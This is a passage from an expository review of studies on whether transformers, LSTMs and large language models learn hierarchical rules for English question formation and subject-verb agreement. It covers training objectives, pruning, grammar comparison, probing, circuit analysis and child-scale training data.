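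Later experiments with nearly the same set-up tracked how scores changed during training. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained 50 copies of a network that differed only in random seed. When the training error had levelled out, every copy scored 0% on the withheld questions, so all of them had learned MOVE-FIRST. Their scores rose only after that, often with large swings. Ahuja and colleagues' networks scored about 5% on the withheld questions after 9,000 steps and averaged roughly 75% after 300,000. Each step used eight examples, so by the end the networks had gone through the 100,000 training examples 24 times.

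Many researchers end training when the score on familiar data stops improving, a practice called early stopping. On the question data, the network follows MOVE-FIRST most strictly at that point, so a study that uses early stopping will report a preference for the linear rule.

Murty and colleagues also tried depths from 2 to 10 layers, with ten seeds each, and found that intermediate depths did better than very shallow or very deep ones. By contrast, Mueller and Linzen found that extra layers mostly helped pre-trained models. The failure of the deepest networks is still unexplained.

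### Which words count towards the error

The earlier negative results came from networks trained with a sequence-to-sequence objective, whereas Murty and colleagues used the language-modelling objective. Ahuja and colleagues noticed that nobody had pointed out this difference, and they tested whether it mattered. Their example is the statement "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", followed by the marker QUEST and the matching question. Written as one string, it has 21 items, counting the full stop and the question mark.

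The statement takes up items 1 to 10, the marker is item 11, and the question runs from item 12 to item 21. First-word accuracy depends on item 12 alone. Under the language-modelling objective, the error on this example is

$$-\log p(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$th item. Under the sequence-to-sequence objective the sum starts at $i = 12$, because the network receives the statement as input and only has to produce the question. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives.

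| Objective | What the network has to predict in this example |
|---|---|
| Language modelling | all 21 items, each from the items before it |
| Sequence-to-sequence | items 12 to 21, with a separate encoder for the statement |
| Prefix language modelling | items 12 to 21, with a single network for statement and question |
| Classification | the auxiliary that begins the question, out of four |
| Cloze completion | the blanks in "__ my walrus __ move the dogs that __ wait?" (does, nothing, do) |

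They trained transformers from scratch under each objective, with five seeds each, on English questions, German questions, the passive, tense reinflection and a task they call simple agreement. In simple agreement, the network is trained only on present-tense sentences and tested on whether it gives "swims" a higher probability than "swim" after "my zebra by the yaks". They left out two combinations of task and objective that made no sense. In nearly all the others, the networks scored close to 100% on sentences like those in training.

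On the withheld sentences, only the language-modelling objective gave high scores on all five tasks. It averaged about 75% on English questions and tense reinflection, and close to 100% on the other three. The sequence-to-sequence networks did well on tense reinflection, where matching the first noun would also succeed, and prefix language modelling did well on the passive. In all other cases, no run under the other four objectives reached 100%. Long training alone therefore does not lead a transformer to MOVE-MAIN, since the networks trained under those objectives also ran for up to 300,000 steps.

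The objective also made a difference to recurrent networks. A two-layer GRU followed MOVE-MAIN on English questions when trained as a language model, but not when trained with the sequence-to-sequence objective. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, a plain GRU had nearly always followed MOVE-FIRST, and at least part of that apparent bias of the architecture came from how they trained it. Training may also explain at least part of the gap between Petty and Frank's transformers, which almost never put the main auxiliary first, and DuSell and Cotterell's plain transformer, which trained on every word and favoured putting the main auxiliary first.

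Predicting the statement may help a language model form the question because it requires tracking agreement. After "my walrus who the yaks do see", the model has to predict that "does" can come next and "do" can't, so it must link the verb to "walrus" across a clause about yaks. A sequence-to-sequence network is given the whole statement and can copy the auxiliary. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that once a network has to account for every word, describing sentences in terms of phrases is the simplest way to do it, and MOVE-MAIN fits that description better than MOVE-FIRST does.

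One of their results does not fit this explanation very well. Prefix language modelling also ignores errors on the statement, yet it matched full language modelling in some settings on German questions and on passives, usually with more layers. On English questions its best average was 60%, with 12 layers, and three of the five runs were perfect. That network processed the statement strictly from left to right, as a language model does. The results were worse when each word of the statement could also draw on later words. Training on errors on the statement therefore helps, but a network can sometimes learn the hierarchical rule without it. Ahuja and colleagues left the reason for further work.

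### Both rules inside one network

A network that follows MOVE-FIRST early in training and MOVE-MAIN later might be changing the first rule into the second, or it might hold both and gradually rely more on the second. Ahuja and colleagues looked for the two rules by switching off parts of the network. Each layer of their transformers had eight attention heads, so a six-layer network had 48. Each head computes a separate weighted sum over the earlier words. They attached an adjustable switch to every head, froze the network's weights and trained only the switches, with a penalty for each head left on. This procedure, called pruning, left every switch either fully on or fully off.

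Which heads remain depends on the examples used to train the switches. The network in this demonstration had trained for 15,000 steps and scored 30% on the withheld questions.

| How the switches were set | Withheld score of the remaining part |
|---|---|
| to do well on the ambiguous training data | 23% |
| to do well on 100 withheld questions | 100% |
| to do well on the training data and badly on the same 100 withheld questions | 0% |

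The part in the last row still got every familiar sentence right, as a learner with only MOVE-FIRST would. The network contained one set of heads that always followed MOVE-MAIN and another that always followed MOVE-FIRST, so its withheld score of 30% did not come from a vague or unreliable rule.

The search chose among about 280 trillion combinations of 48 switches and used some of the withheld questions, so it might have built the rules instead of finding them. Ahuja and colleagues therefore ran it on networks with random weights, where it found neither rule. They also retrained the network after adding 10,000 deciding examples that fit only MOVE-MAIN. The whole network then generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps, and the search could no longer find a part that scored 0%. The lowest score across 128 search settings was 25%, which is what guessing among four auxiliaries would give.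 When the 10,000 added examples fit only MOVE-FIRST, the search found no part that followed MOVE-MAIN and still got the familiar sentences right. A network seems to develop a part for a rule only if the rule fits all of its training data.

Repeating the search every 1,000 steps showed when each part formed. The MOVE-FIRST part was there by about 6,000 steps and the MOVE-MAIN part by about 9,000, long before the whole network's answers reflected MOVE-MAIN. Both parts could still be found at the end of training, so the linear rule remains while the balance between the two shifts. The same pattern appeared in tense reinflection and simple agreement.

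It does not hold for all transformers. In networks with one head per layer, the search found neither part, although those networks averaged about 70% on the withheld questions, compared with 60% for networks with four heads per layer. How the one-head networks reach that score is unknown.

### Weighing grammars again

To explain why the balance tips towards the hierarchical rule, Ahuja and colleagues took up Perfors and colleagues' method of weighing a grammar's simplicity (the prior) against its fit to the data (the likelihood). A grammar's posterior probability is proportional to the product of the two. For a grammar $G$ with $n$ categories, such as "singular noun phrase", they compute the prior as

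$$p(G) = 2^{-n}\prod_{k=1}^{n} 2^{-r_k}\, q_k \prod_{i=1}^{r_k} w_{k,i}$$

Here $r_k$ is the number of rules for expanding category $k$, $q_k$ is the prior probability of the frequencies with which the category uses those rules, and $w_{k,i}$ is the probability of the content of one rule. The factor $2^{-n}$ halves the prior for each additional category, and $2^{-r_k}$ does the same for each additional rule. Each rule also multiplies the prior by its own $w_{k,i}$, which is less than one. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities the grammar gives to each sentence type in the data, where a type is a sequence of word classes such as "determiner, singular noun, verb".

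They applied this to simple agreement, because a grammar for single sentences is much easier to write than one for pairs of statements and questions. They compared four grammars. The hierarchical grammar builds sentences out of phrases and follows AGREE-SUBJECT. The linear grammar produces sentences word by word from left to right and follows AGREE-RECENT. A third grammar lists the sentence types, and a fourth, the one-state grammar, lets any word class follow any other. The data consisted of the 120 sentence types that both the hierarchical and linear grammars allow. They scored each grammar by adding the logarithms of its probabilities and preferred the one with the total closest to zero.

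| Grammar | Prior (simplicity) | Likelihood (fit) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 |
| linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 |
| list | −4567 | −574 | −5141 |
| one-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 |

The list gives each of its 120 types a probability of 1/120, so its fit is 120 × ln(1/120), or about −574, and no grammar can do better. But it is by far the least simple, because it needs a separate rule for every type. The hierarchical and linear grammars fit almost equally well, but the hierarchical one is smaller, with 38 rules and 25 categories compared with 63 and 41 for the linear one. Their totals differ by 229, so the hierarchical grammar is about $10^{99}$ times as probable. Transformers trained as language models on sentences of these 120 types chose the verb that AGREE-SUBJECT predicts close to 100% of the time.

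Ahuja and colleagues then made a data set with only 12 sentence types and no relative clauses. The one-state grammar scored highest, at −172, ahead of the hierarchical grammar (−203), the linear one (−220) and the list (−311). With so few sentence types, a grammar with phrases does not fit the data well enough to make up for its complexity. Transformers trained on these data scored about 50% on the withheld sentences, so they preferred neither rule. No depth produced a hierarchical preference, as networks with more than four layers scored much the same and networks with two layers scored about 0%, which means they followed AGREE-RECENT.

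The comparison of grammars correctly predicts which data set leads to the hierarchical rule. It does not predict how the two-layer networks behave, because the linear grammar scored worse than the hierarchical one on both data sets. The ranking on the 120 types held when the researchers changed the settings of the prior and when a program simplified the grammars by merging categories, though merging shrank the gap from 229 to 67. On the 12 types, the hierarchical grammar won after merging, with a score of −155, but only because it now also allowed sentences that break AGREE-SUBJECT.

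This evidence comes from two data sets and one task. Ahuja and colleagues describe it as a correlation and do not claim that a transformer contains such a grammar. Qin and colleagues also object that the account explains neither why the hierarchical rule appears so late nor why copies of the same network end up with different rules. A learner that always chose the most probable grammar would choose the same one every time.

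### The copied statements

The set of 120 types is more varied than the set of 12 and, unlike the smaller set, includes relative clauses. Qin and colleagues separated these two differences by changing the training data for questions, where half of the 100,000 examples are statements to copy. The copying task was meant to make the withheld sentence type familiar, but it had a much larger effect than that.

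Qin and colleagues left the questions unchanged and varied the copying examples. One training set had no copying examples, one had only centre-embedded statements, which have a clause inside the subject ("My walrus who doesn't sing does move"), and one had only statements without centre embedding. They trained 50 networks on each set, and all of them scored 100% on familiar questions. Without centre-embedded statements to copy, none of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule, whereas networks that copied only centre-embedded statements strongly favoured it.

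The networks trained without any centre-embedded statements hadn't learned MOVE-FIRST either. They scored around 25% on the withheld examples, which is what guessing would give, so these sentences were probably too unfamiliar. When 1% of the copying examples (about 500 of 50,000) were centre-embedded, the networks reliably scored 0%. Those examples were enough for the networks to handle the sentence type but too few to draw them away from the linear rule.

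Qin and colleagues attribute the effect to the demands of predicting the next word. If relative clauses come only at the end of a sentence, each verb is close to its subject, and a network can rely on short word sequences. Centre embedding puts clauses of varying length between the subject and the verb, and the network has to keep track of two subject-verb pairs at once. Representing the sentence as a tree is then more compact than storing all the possible sequences. This explanation agrees with the finding that a network learns more from having to predict the statement, and with Ahuja and colleagues' observation that removing the copying task sharply lowered scores on English questions.

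Copying statements gave the networks no examples of how to form a question, but it still affected how they formed questions. Dai and colleagues later found this kind of indirect evidence in Wikipedia text. The result also bears on the dispute about how children learn the question rule. Legate and Yang counted the questions that could show a child which rule is right, but statements like "The dog that is in the corner is hungry" may matter too, although they are consistent with MOVE-FIRST. Qin and colleagues connect their result with the linguist David Lightfoot's view that a child needs only simple examples of a rule if the rest of the input is rich. However, their networks received tens of thousands of centre-embedded statements made from a vocabulary of 72 items, and nobody has shown that children hear anything like that proportion of such statements.

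For tense reinflection, they could put centre-embedded sentences directly into the task, using phrases such as "the keys that unlocked the cabinets", which fit both agreement rules. They varied the share of these sentences from 5% to 95% of the training data. The rest had prepositional phrases such as "to the cabinets". At 5%, most networks scored below chance on withheld sentences with a prepositional phrase and around chance on those with a relative clause. At 50%, most succeeded on both. Clauses whose verb has the main subject as its own subject, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinet", helped more than clauses such as "the keys that the bear uses". In question formation, the two kinds of clause helped equally.

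### Measuring instability

Even with helpful data, some runs went wrong, and their withheld scores often jumped up and down throughout training. Qin and colleagues measured this with total variation, the average size of the change in score from one check to the next,

$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \left|Acc_t - Acc_{t-1}\right|$$

where $Acc_t$ is the withheld score at check $t$ and $|T|$ is the number of changes. Here are three invented runs, each with six checks and so five changes.

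| Run | Scores | Changes | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 20, 60, 90, 100, 100 | 20, 40, 30, 10, 0 | 100 / 5 = 20 |
| B | 0, 80, 10, 90, 20, 100 | 80, 70, 80, 70, 80 | 380 / 5 = 76 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 / 5 = 0 |

Runs A and B start and end with the same scores, but B's last score depends on when training stopped. Run C is perfectly stable and always follows MOVE-FIRST, so a low value doesn't show which rule the network learned. The real runs had about 150 checks, one every 2,000 steps. A steady climb from 0% to 100% would score less than one point on this measure, so a high value can only come from repeated swings.

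Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of five mixtures of centre-embedded and other copying examples and compared total variation with the final score. In every mixture, the stable runs ended at 100% or 0%, and the unstable ones ended anywhere in between. The mixture affected how many runs became stable and which rule they learned. When nearly all the copying examples were of one kind, most runs became stable. When a tenth of them lacked centre embedding, some stable runs ended at 100% and others at 0%. Qin and colleagues conclude that late hierarchical generalisation comes from competition between parts of the data that favour different rules. On their account, a network whose data all favour one rule adopts it without a long delay.

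Whether a network settles on a rule at all depends on how varied its training sentences are. The researchers measured variety by counting the different syntax trees in the copying examples. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree, so they count as one. The researchers kept all the copied statements centre-embedded and changed only the number of trees.

| Different trees | What the networks did |
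|---|---|
| fewer than 5 | trained stably but memorised sentence types |
| 5 to 20 | swung between high and low scores |
| 50 or more | settled reliably on MOVE-MAIN |

A memorising network trained with one type of copied statement applied MOVE-MAIN to withheld questions built from that type or a similar one, but its score fell to the 25% expected from guessing as the trees became less similar. With five types, similarity no longer predicted the score. Qin and colleagues found the same three stages when 99% of the copied statements lacked centre embedding and they varied the trees in the remaining 1%, except that the networks with the most varied data settled on MOVE-FIRST. Variety makes a network adopt a general rule, and centre embedding determines whether that rule is MOVE-MAIN or MOVE-FIRST.

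### Eighty runs of the same network

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined the spread between runs more closely in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, first posted in 2025. They trained 80 copies of each network on the question data for 600,000 steps, twice as long as the earlier studies. When a tenth of the copied statements were centre-embedded, the average withheld score rose abruptly from near 0% to about 80%. Some runs followed MOVE-FIRST and scored 0%, while the others scored between 80% and 100%. More centre-embedded statements made the hierarchical rule, MOVE-MAIN, more likely. Even with the longer training, though, some runs still ended at 0% when all the copied statements were centre-embedded. Zhao and colleagues suspect that even these data had too little variety.

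Networks of different depths also differed in ways that can't be seen from an average. When 90% of the statements were centre-embedded, the three-layer networks clustered around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most of the six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. If 70 of 100 six-layer runs scored 100% and the other 30 scored 0%, their average would also be 70%, but each network would be applying one rule consistently. The three-layer networks apply neither rule consistently, and Zhao and colleagues think they are too small to learn either one fully.

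First-word accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, which can make small differences between networks look large. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the probability the networks gave to the correct answers. The networks still fell into two groups, and a statistical test showed that the split was unlikely to be due to chance.

A split like this is easy to miss with few runs. If three quarters of all runs end at 100% and the rest at 0%, a researcher who trains five networks has about a 24% chance ($0.75^5$) of getting five perfect scores, and could then wrongly report that the design always learns MOVE-MAIN.

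## How trained networks compute agreement and questions, 2018 to 2026

Two networks with the same test score may compute their answers differently. One could have a single mechanism that connects any subject with its verb, and the other separate mechanisms for prepositional phrases, relative clauses and common verbs. More test sentences can distinguish the two only if researchers think of ones on which they would differ. Researchers have therefore also looked inside the networks. Most studied agreement, because it is clear what to look for. The network has to record whether the subject is singular or plural and pass that on to the verb.

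Researchers use three main methods to study how trained networks compute agreement and questions. Probing means training a small separate program to read a feature, such as the subject's number, from the network's activations, which are the values it computes while processing a sentence. Ablation means switching off part of the network, or holding it at its average value, and measuring how much worse the network does. Patching means running the network on two paired sentences, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", copying some activations from one run into the other, and checking whether the predicted verb changes.

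A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network. McCoy and colleagues' probes could identify the main auxiliary even in networks that moved the wrong auxiliary to the front of the question. Ablation and patching test whether the network uses the information.

### Number in LSTMs

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied the English LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues' study of nonsense sentences. They recorded its activations on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb, and trained probes to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. In the upper of its two layers, probes of the cell state were right 91% of the time when the LSTM chose the correct verb and 65% when it chose the wrong one. In the lower layer the figures were 76% and 58%.

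They then trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it at the others. The probe trained at the subject did poorly on later words, but probes trained on the words between subject and verb worked well at one another's positions. The LSTM seems to record number in one form when it processes the subject and then hold it in another form until the verb. In sentences the LSTM got wrong, number was already poorly encoded at the subject and the next word, before any attractor. After the attractor, the probes did worse than guessing. So some attraction errors start at the subject, and the attractor makes them worse.

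To test whether the LSTM uses this record, Giulianelli and colleagues slightly adjusted its activations after the subject to move the probe's prediction towards the correct number. Accuracy on Gulordava and colleagues' English test rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. The test is small, so these gains amount to only three and eighteen sentences, and the adjustment itself supplied the correct number. The experiment shows that the LSTM uses the information the probe reads, but not how it decides which noun's number to store.

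In 2019 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that only two of the same LSTM's 1,300 units carried number over longer distances, one for singular subjects and one for plural subjects. Switching off either unit lowered accuracy to near chance on sentences where a subject of the corresponding number was followed by an attractor. Other units, whose activity followed the structure of the sentence, helped control when these two units stored and released the number.

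The LSTM keeps the subject's number while it processes a noun inside a phrase, which is evidence of a structural rule. The rule is limited because the two units that store this number can hold it for only one subject at a time, which is why the LSTM had trouble with nested clauses.

### Finding and editing number in transformers

A transformer has no cell state to hold the subject's number, so researchers look for the layer and the word where it is available. Besides attention heads, they examine neurons, which are single values that a layer computes from one word's vector.

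*Derivational Probing* (2025) used a probe that recovers a sentence's whole tree from BERT's vectors. The probe learns a table of weights $B$ such that the distance $\lVert Bh_i - Bh_j \rVert$ between two words' vectors matches the number of steps between the words in the tree. It could recover small phrases, such as the subject, from lower layers than the links between the main verb and its phrases. In sentences like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", the layer at which the overall structure formed differed between BERT's successes and failures. But the smaller BERT got 984 of 1,000 pairs right, so the comparison for that model includes only 16 failures.

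Two groups that included Linzen tested whether transformers use such information. In 2021 Matthew Finlayson and colleagues measured how much individual neurons in GPT-2 and other language models contributed to the choice of verb form. They found that the models used two distinct mechanisms for different sentence structures, and that sentences with similar structures relied on similar neurons. Since a single rule for all subjects should not require two mechanisms, the result suggests that the models learned a few partial rules, each covering a family of constructions.

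In 2023 Sophie Hao and Tal Linzen found that BERT represents grammatical number (singular or plural) as a direction in its vectors, and that moving a vector along this direction has a predictable effect on the verb form BERT predicts. The edit worked on the subject's vector in the first layer and on the verb's vector in the last. In the middle layers, the number information was spread over several words. This is good evidence that BERT has a general category of number and does not just store which nouns go with which verbs. The study does not show how BERT identifies the subject.

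Other studies used prompts with no intervening noun, so their results can't separate AGREE-SUBJECT from AGREE-RECENT. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, looked for the attention heads that make the smallest GPT-2 continue "Alice" with "walks" and "Alice and Bob" with "walk". A circuit is a small set of parts that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. For singular names, a circuit of 12 of the 144 heads scored 65%, close to the full model's 70%. For plural subjects, a circuit of 23 heads scored 53%, barely better than guessing, while the full model scored 88%. A mixture of harder sentences needed 125 heads. Africa suggests that the heads may simply attend to the first word or to a name rather than compute agreement. The study doesn't establish whether the model uses a rule or a set of special cases.

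*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) tested five families of multilingual models on 29 languages. Each prompt resembled an entry in a verb table, with the infinitive, a pronoun and a space for the verb form. The researchers patched one attention head at a time and found that the models rely on similar heads for languages whose verbs change with the subject. English resembled those languages more in the third person singular, the only form in which its ordinary verbs take an ending. The models therefore share some machinery for verb endings across languages, but the pronoun is the only possible subject in these prompts, so they don't test whether the models can pick out the subject from other nouns.

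### How an agreement circuit forms

Pythia is a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked agreement in a Pythia model with about a billion weights and in ten Pythia models with 410 million weights and different random seeds. They used pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", and counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right verb form after both.

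Up to step 512 of 143,000, the models always preferred singular verbs, as Michaelov and Arnett had found. By step 2,000, the larger model got 99.0% of pairs right, and the smaller ones had a median of 96.9%. At the end of training, these figures were 94.8% and 91.7%. Judging by the scores, the models learned agreement in the first 2% of training and changed little afterwards.

The parts responsible kept changing, however. To measure this, Yao and colleagues defined a model's preference $G$ as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong verb. They then scored any set of parts in two ways:

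$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{average}}}{G} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{patched}}}{G - G_{\text{paired}}}$$

Here $G_{\text{average}}$ is the preference when the parts are held at their average activations, $G_{\text{patched}}$ is the preference when they take their activations from the paired sentence, and $G_{\text{paired}}$ is the model's ordinary preference on the paired sentence, all for the same two verbs. In the finished larger model, $G$ was 3.48 and $G_{\text{paired}}$ was −3.48. Holding a circuit of 18 neurons and one head at its average activations lowered the preference to 0.76, so its necessity was 78%. Patching the circuit lowered the preference to −2.29, a shift of 5.77 out of the 6.96 difference between the two sentences, so its sufficiency was 83%.

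The table shows how the larger model's circuit changed during training. The second column gives the smallest number of neurons at the subject that together reached 50% on both scores. The last column gives the lower of the two scores for the leading head on its own.

| Training step | Neurons needed | Leading attention head | Score of that head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | layer 15, head 7 | 49% |
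| 8,000 | 42 | layer 15, head 7 | 43% |
| 18,000 | 21 | layer 13, head 7 | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | layer 13, head 7 | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | layer 13, head 7 | 67% |

Although the number of neurons fell, the important ones stayed largely the same. Of the 21 neurons at step 18,000, 20 were also among the 41 at step 50,000. Over time these neurons came to act through the head in layer 13 instead of the one in layer 15. The smaller models changed in similar ways. In eight of the ten, the number of neurons needed fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. In the other two, the training error had suddenly jumped and the number of neurons had risen again. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs.

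A circuit found early in training may therefore not describe the finished model, even if the model's scores have hardly changed. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, scattered circuit supports the development of a more specialised one, but they do not explain the reorganisation. Small networks trained on questions also reorganise while their scores stay constant, since Ahuja and colleagues found parts that follow opposite rules inside networks that scored perfectly on familiar sentences.

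In the final circuit, ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to plural nouns at the subject. They respond to singular nouns about as weakly as to words that aren't nouns, so the circuit treats singular as the absence of a plural signal. The head in layer 13 then copies the signal to the last word before the verb. There, eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the probabilities of the verb forms, three in favour of the right form and five against it. Holding those five at their average activation strengthened the preference for the right form by about 25%.

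The signal occupies just one direction in the head's 256-number output. Patching that direction alone changed the verb preference about as much as patching the whole output. Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand and don't claim that the circuit is complete.

### From prepositional phrases to relative clauses

Yao and colleagues found this circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases, then tested it on other kinds.

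| Sentence | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| relative clause without its own subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| relative clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

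The circuit carries over almost fully to relative clauses. Copying its activations from a sentence with a relative clause into one with a prepositional phrase moved the verb preference 95% to 97% of the way to the opposite grammatical number, and copying in the other direction moved it 72% to 78% of the way. These results imply that the model did not learn the two constructions as separate special cases.

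Adding an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", lowered the circuit's sufficiency to 42%. The model still strongly preferred the right verb, so parts outside the circuit must take over. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons that adjust the verb may work only directly after a noun phrase. AGREE-SUBJECT has no such restriction, so those neurons are closer to handling a special case than to applying that rule.

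In all the examples in the table, the subject is the first noun, so AGREE-FIRST would also get them right. But the researchers also tested sentences like "At the office, the guard near the doctors", where the circuit's sufficiency was 85%. The model's preference followed whether the subject ("guard" here) was singular or plural, although another noun ("office") came first. These sentences nearly meet the stricter test that rules out both AGREE-FIRST and AGREE-RECENT, but the noun in the opening phrase was always singular.

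There is therefore strong evidence that the model has a general number signal and a route to the verb that several constructions share. The evidence that it has learned the structural part of the rule is weaker. The circuit explains how the number of "guard" reaches the verb, but not how the attention head selects "guard" instead of "doctors" as the source of its signal, which is where AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-RECENT differ.

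### Predicting the question rule from attention

Researchers have tried to predict from a network's internals which rule it will follow when forming questions. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 79 transformers on the ambiguous question data with Qin and colleagues' procedure. The networks had the same design and differed essentially only in random seed. All were perfect on familiar sentences, but on the withheld ones some followed MOVE-MAIN and others MOVE-FIRST.

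Li and colleagues measured attention only on familiar sentences, at the marker QUEST, where the network is about to produce the question's first word. They looked for heads that placed more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary, such as "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". A network counted as having such a head if one in its first three layers did this on at least 80% of familiar sentences, and 59 networks met this criterion. A network counts as following MOVE-MAIN if it gives the main auxiliary a probability above 50% on the withheld sentences. The reported precision (0.76) and recall (0.85) imply these counts:

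| | Follows MOVE-MAIN | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Has such a head | 45 | 14 |
| Has no such head | 8 | 12 |

About 76% of the networks with the head followed MOVE-MAIN, compared with 40% of those without it. Because 53 of the 79 networks followed MOVE-MAIN, always guessing that rule would be right for 67% of them, while predicting from the head is right for 72%. The head was better at identifying the networks that clustered together as clearly hierarchical. Given one of those networks and one other, ranking them by the head was correct 76% of the time, where chance is 50%.

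It is not clear why the head predicts anything. Li and colleagues call it a main-auxiliary detector, but in familiar sentences the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that detected the first auxiliary would produce the same pattern.

Replacing the head's attention with its average pattern, or spreading it evenly over the preceding words, changed the score on withheld questions by less than one percentage point, and the score on familiar sentences stayed at 100%. The networks may have other parts that do the same job, in which case removing one would change little. The head is therefore a sign of the hierarchical rule in some networks, but there is no evidence that it carries out the rule.

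In a larger experiment, Li and colleagues trained 270 networks to recognise well-formed bracket strings such as "(())". The training data fit both a hierarchical rule about nesting and a simple rule that counts brackets. One type of attention head predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, even though disabling attention in networks with that head made them follow the rule more closely.

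### Phrase structure in a large language model

The networks that form questions are tiny and handle only an artificial language. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied question formation and tense reinflection in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Given a worked example in the prompt, the model scored above 96% on both tasks. Some of the statements it had to turn into questions had a relative clause in the subject, as in "the professor who the painter will encourage".

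Their hypothesis concerns how a list of numbers can represent structure. Simply adding up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same result as for "dogs chase cats". The order matters if the network first combines each word with its role, such as subject or object. They describe the resulting vector as

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $f_i$ is a vector for the word, $r_i$ is a vector for its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. The table $W$ and the vector $b$ convert the result into the model's own format. McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to GPT-OSS's vectors. They then replaced the vectors for the input sentence, in every layer, with the equation's output and let the model finish the task.

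The best roles described each word's place in the sentence, such as "adjective modifying the direct object", together with the place of the word whose vector it contributed to. With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on all six tasks the researchers tried. The equation also worked for words in roles they had left out when fitting it. On question formation and tense reinflection, it did clearly better than it could have if the model had stored each pairing of word and role as a separate special case.

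Changing the roles also changed the model's answers in tense reinflection. When McCoy and colleagues edited the vectors so that a phrase attached to the object became attached to the subject, the model answered as if it had received the rearranged sentence in 98% of cases for adjectives, 89% for prepositional phrases and 96% for relative clauses. The model also changed verbs inside relative clauses when the move required it. For example, if "who helped the guard" moves from "the spy" to "the poets", its present-tense verb has to change from "helps" to "help". Edits based on word order instead of phrases mostly failed.

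This is the strongest evidence so far that a network uses phrase structure to choose a verb form. It doesn't show how GPT-OSS works out the structure from the words, because the researchers supplied the roles, using a separate parsing procedure for each task. The model also doesn't represent every sentence mainly by its phrases. In seven language models, including GPT-OSS, roles based on word position fitted the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence much better than roles based on syntax did.

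The evidence is weaker for question formation. The comparison between edits that follow phrases and edits that follow word order covered only tense reinflection and passives. On questions, roles based on phrases reproduced GPT-OSS's behaviour better than roles based on word position, but the position-based roles also did reasonably well.

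## Learning from as much text as a child hears, 2023 to 2026

Models trained on billions of words form questions well. But a child hears at most about ten million words a year, so the models' success does not show whether a child could learn the question rule without a built-in preference for it. Researchers have therefore trained networks on amounts and kinds of text that a child might hear, and tested them on questions and agreement.

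### Transcripts of speech to children

Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained ten LSTMs and ten transformers to predict the next word in the North American English part of CHILDES, the archive that Legate and Yang had searched for deciding questions. They removed the children's own speech, which left 9.6 million words, and used about 8.5 million of those for training. By one estimate, American children hear 10 to 33 million words by age three, so the networks got slightly less than the low end of that range.

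After training on this text, both designs predicted unseen speech better than a model that counts five-word sequences (a perplexity of about 20, compared with 24). Most copies also scored above 90% on most parts of Zorro, a collection of minimal pairs built from words that are common in speech to children.

Zorro has no yes/no questions, so Yedetore and colleagues wrote their own test. They gave a model six versions of each question, where earlier tests had given two. They made the versions from a statement such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try" by copying either auxiliary to the front and then deleting the original first auxiliary, the original main auxiliary or neither.

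| Auxiliary in front | Auxiliary left out | Resulting question |
|---|---|---|
| first | first | Has the dog who seen a boy did try? |
| first | main | Has the dog who has seen a boy try? |
| first | none | Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? |
| main | first | Did the dog who seen a boy did try? |
| main | main | Did the dog who has seen a boy try? |
| main | none | Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? |

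MOVE-FIRST gives the question at the top of the table, and MOVE-MAIN gives the correct question, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" The networks most often gave the highest probability to "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which neither rule produces. It differs from the correct question only in its first word, and only the final verb shows that "has" is wrong, because "has" would need "tried" instead of "try". The correct question was their second least common choice. That question and the doubled version, "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?", together accounted for 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers', compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the six options.

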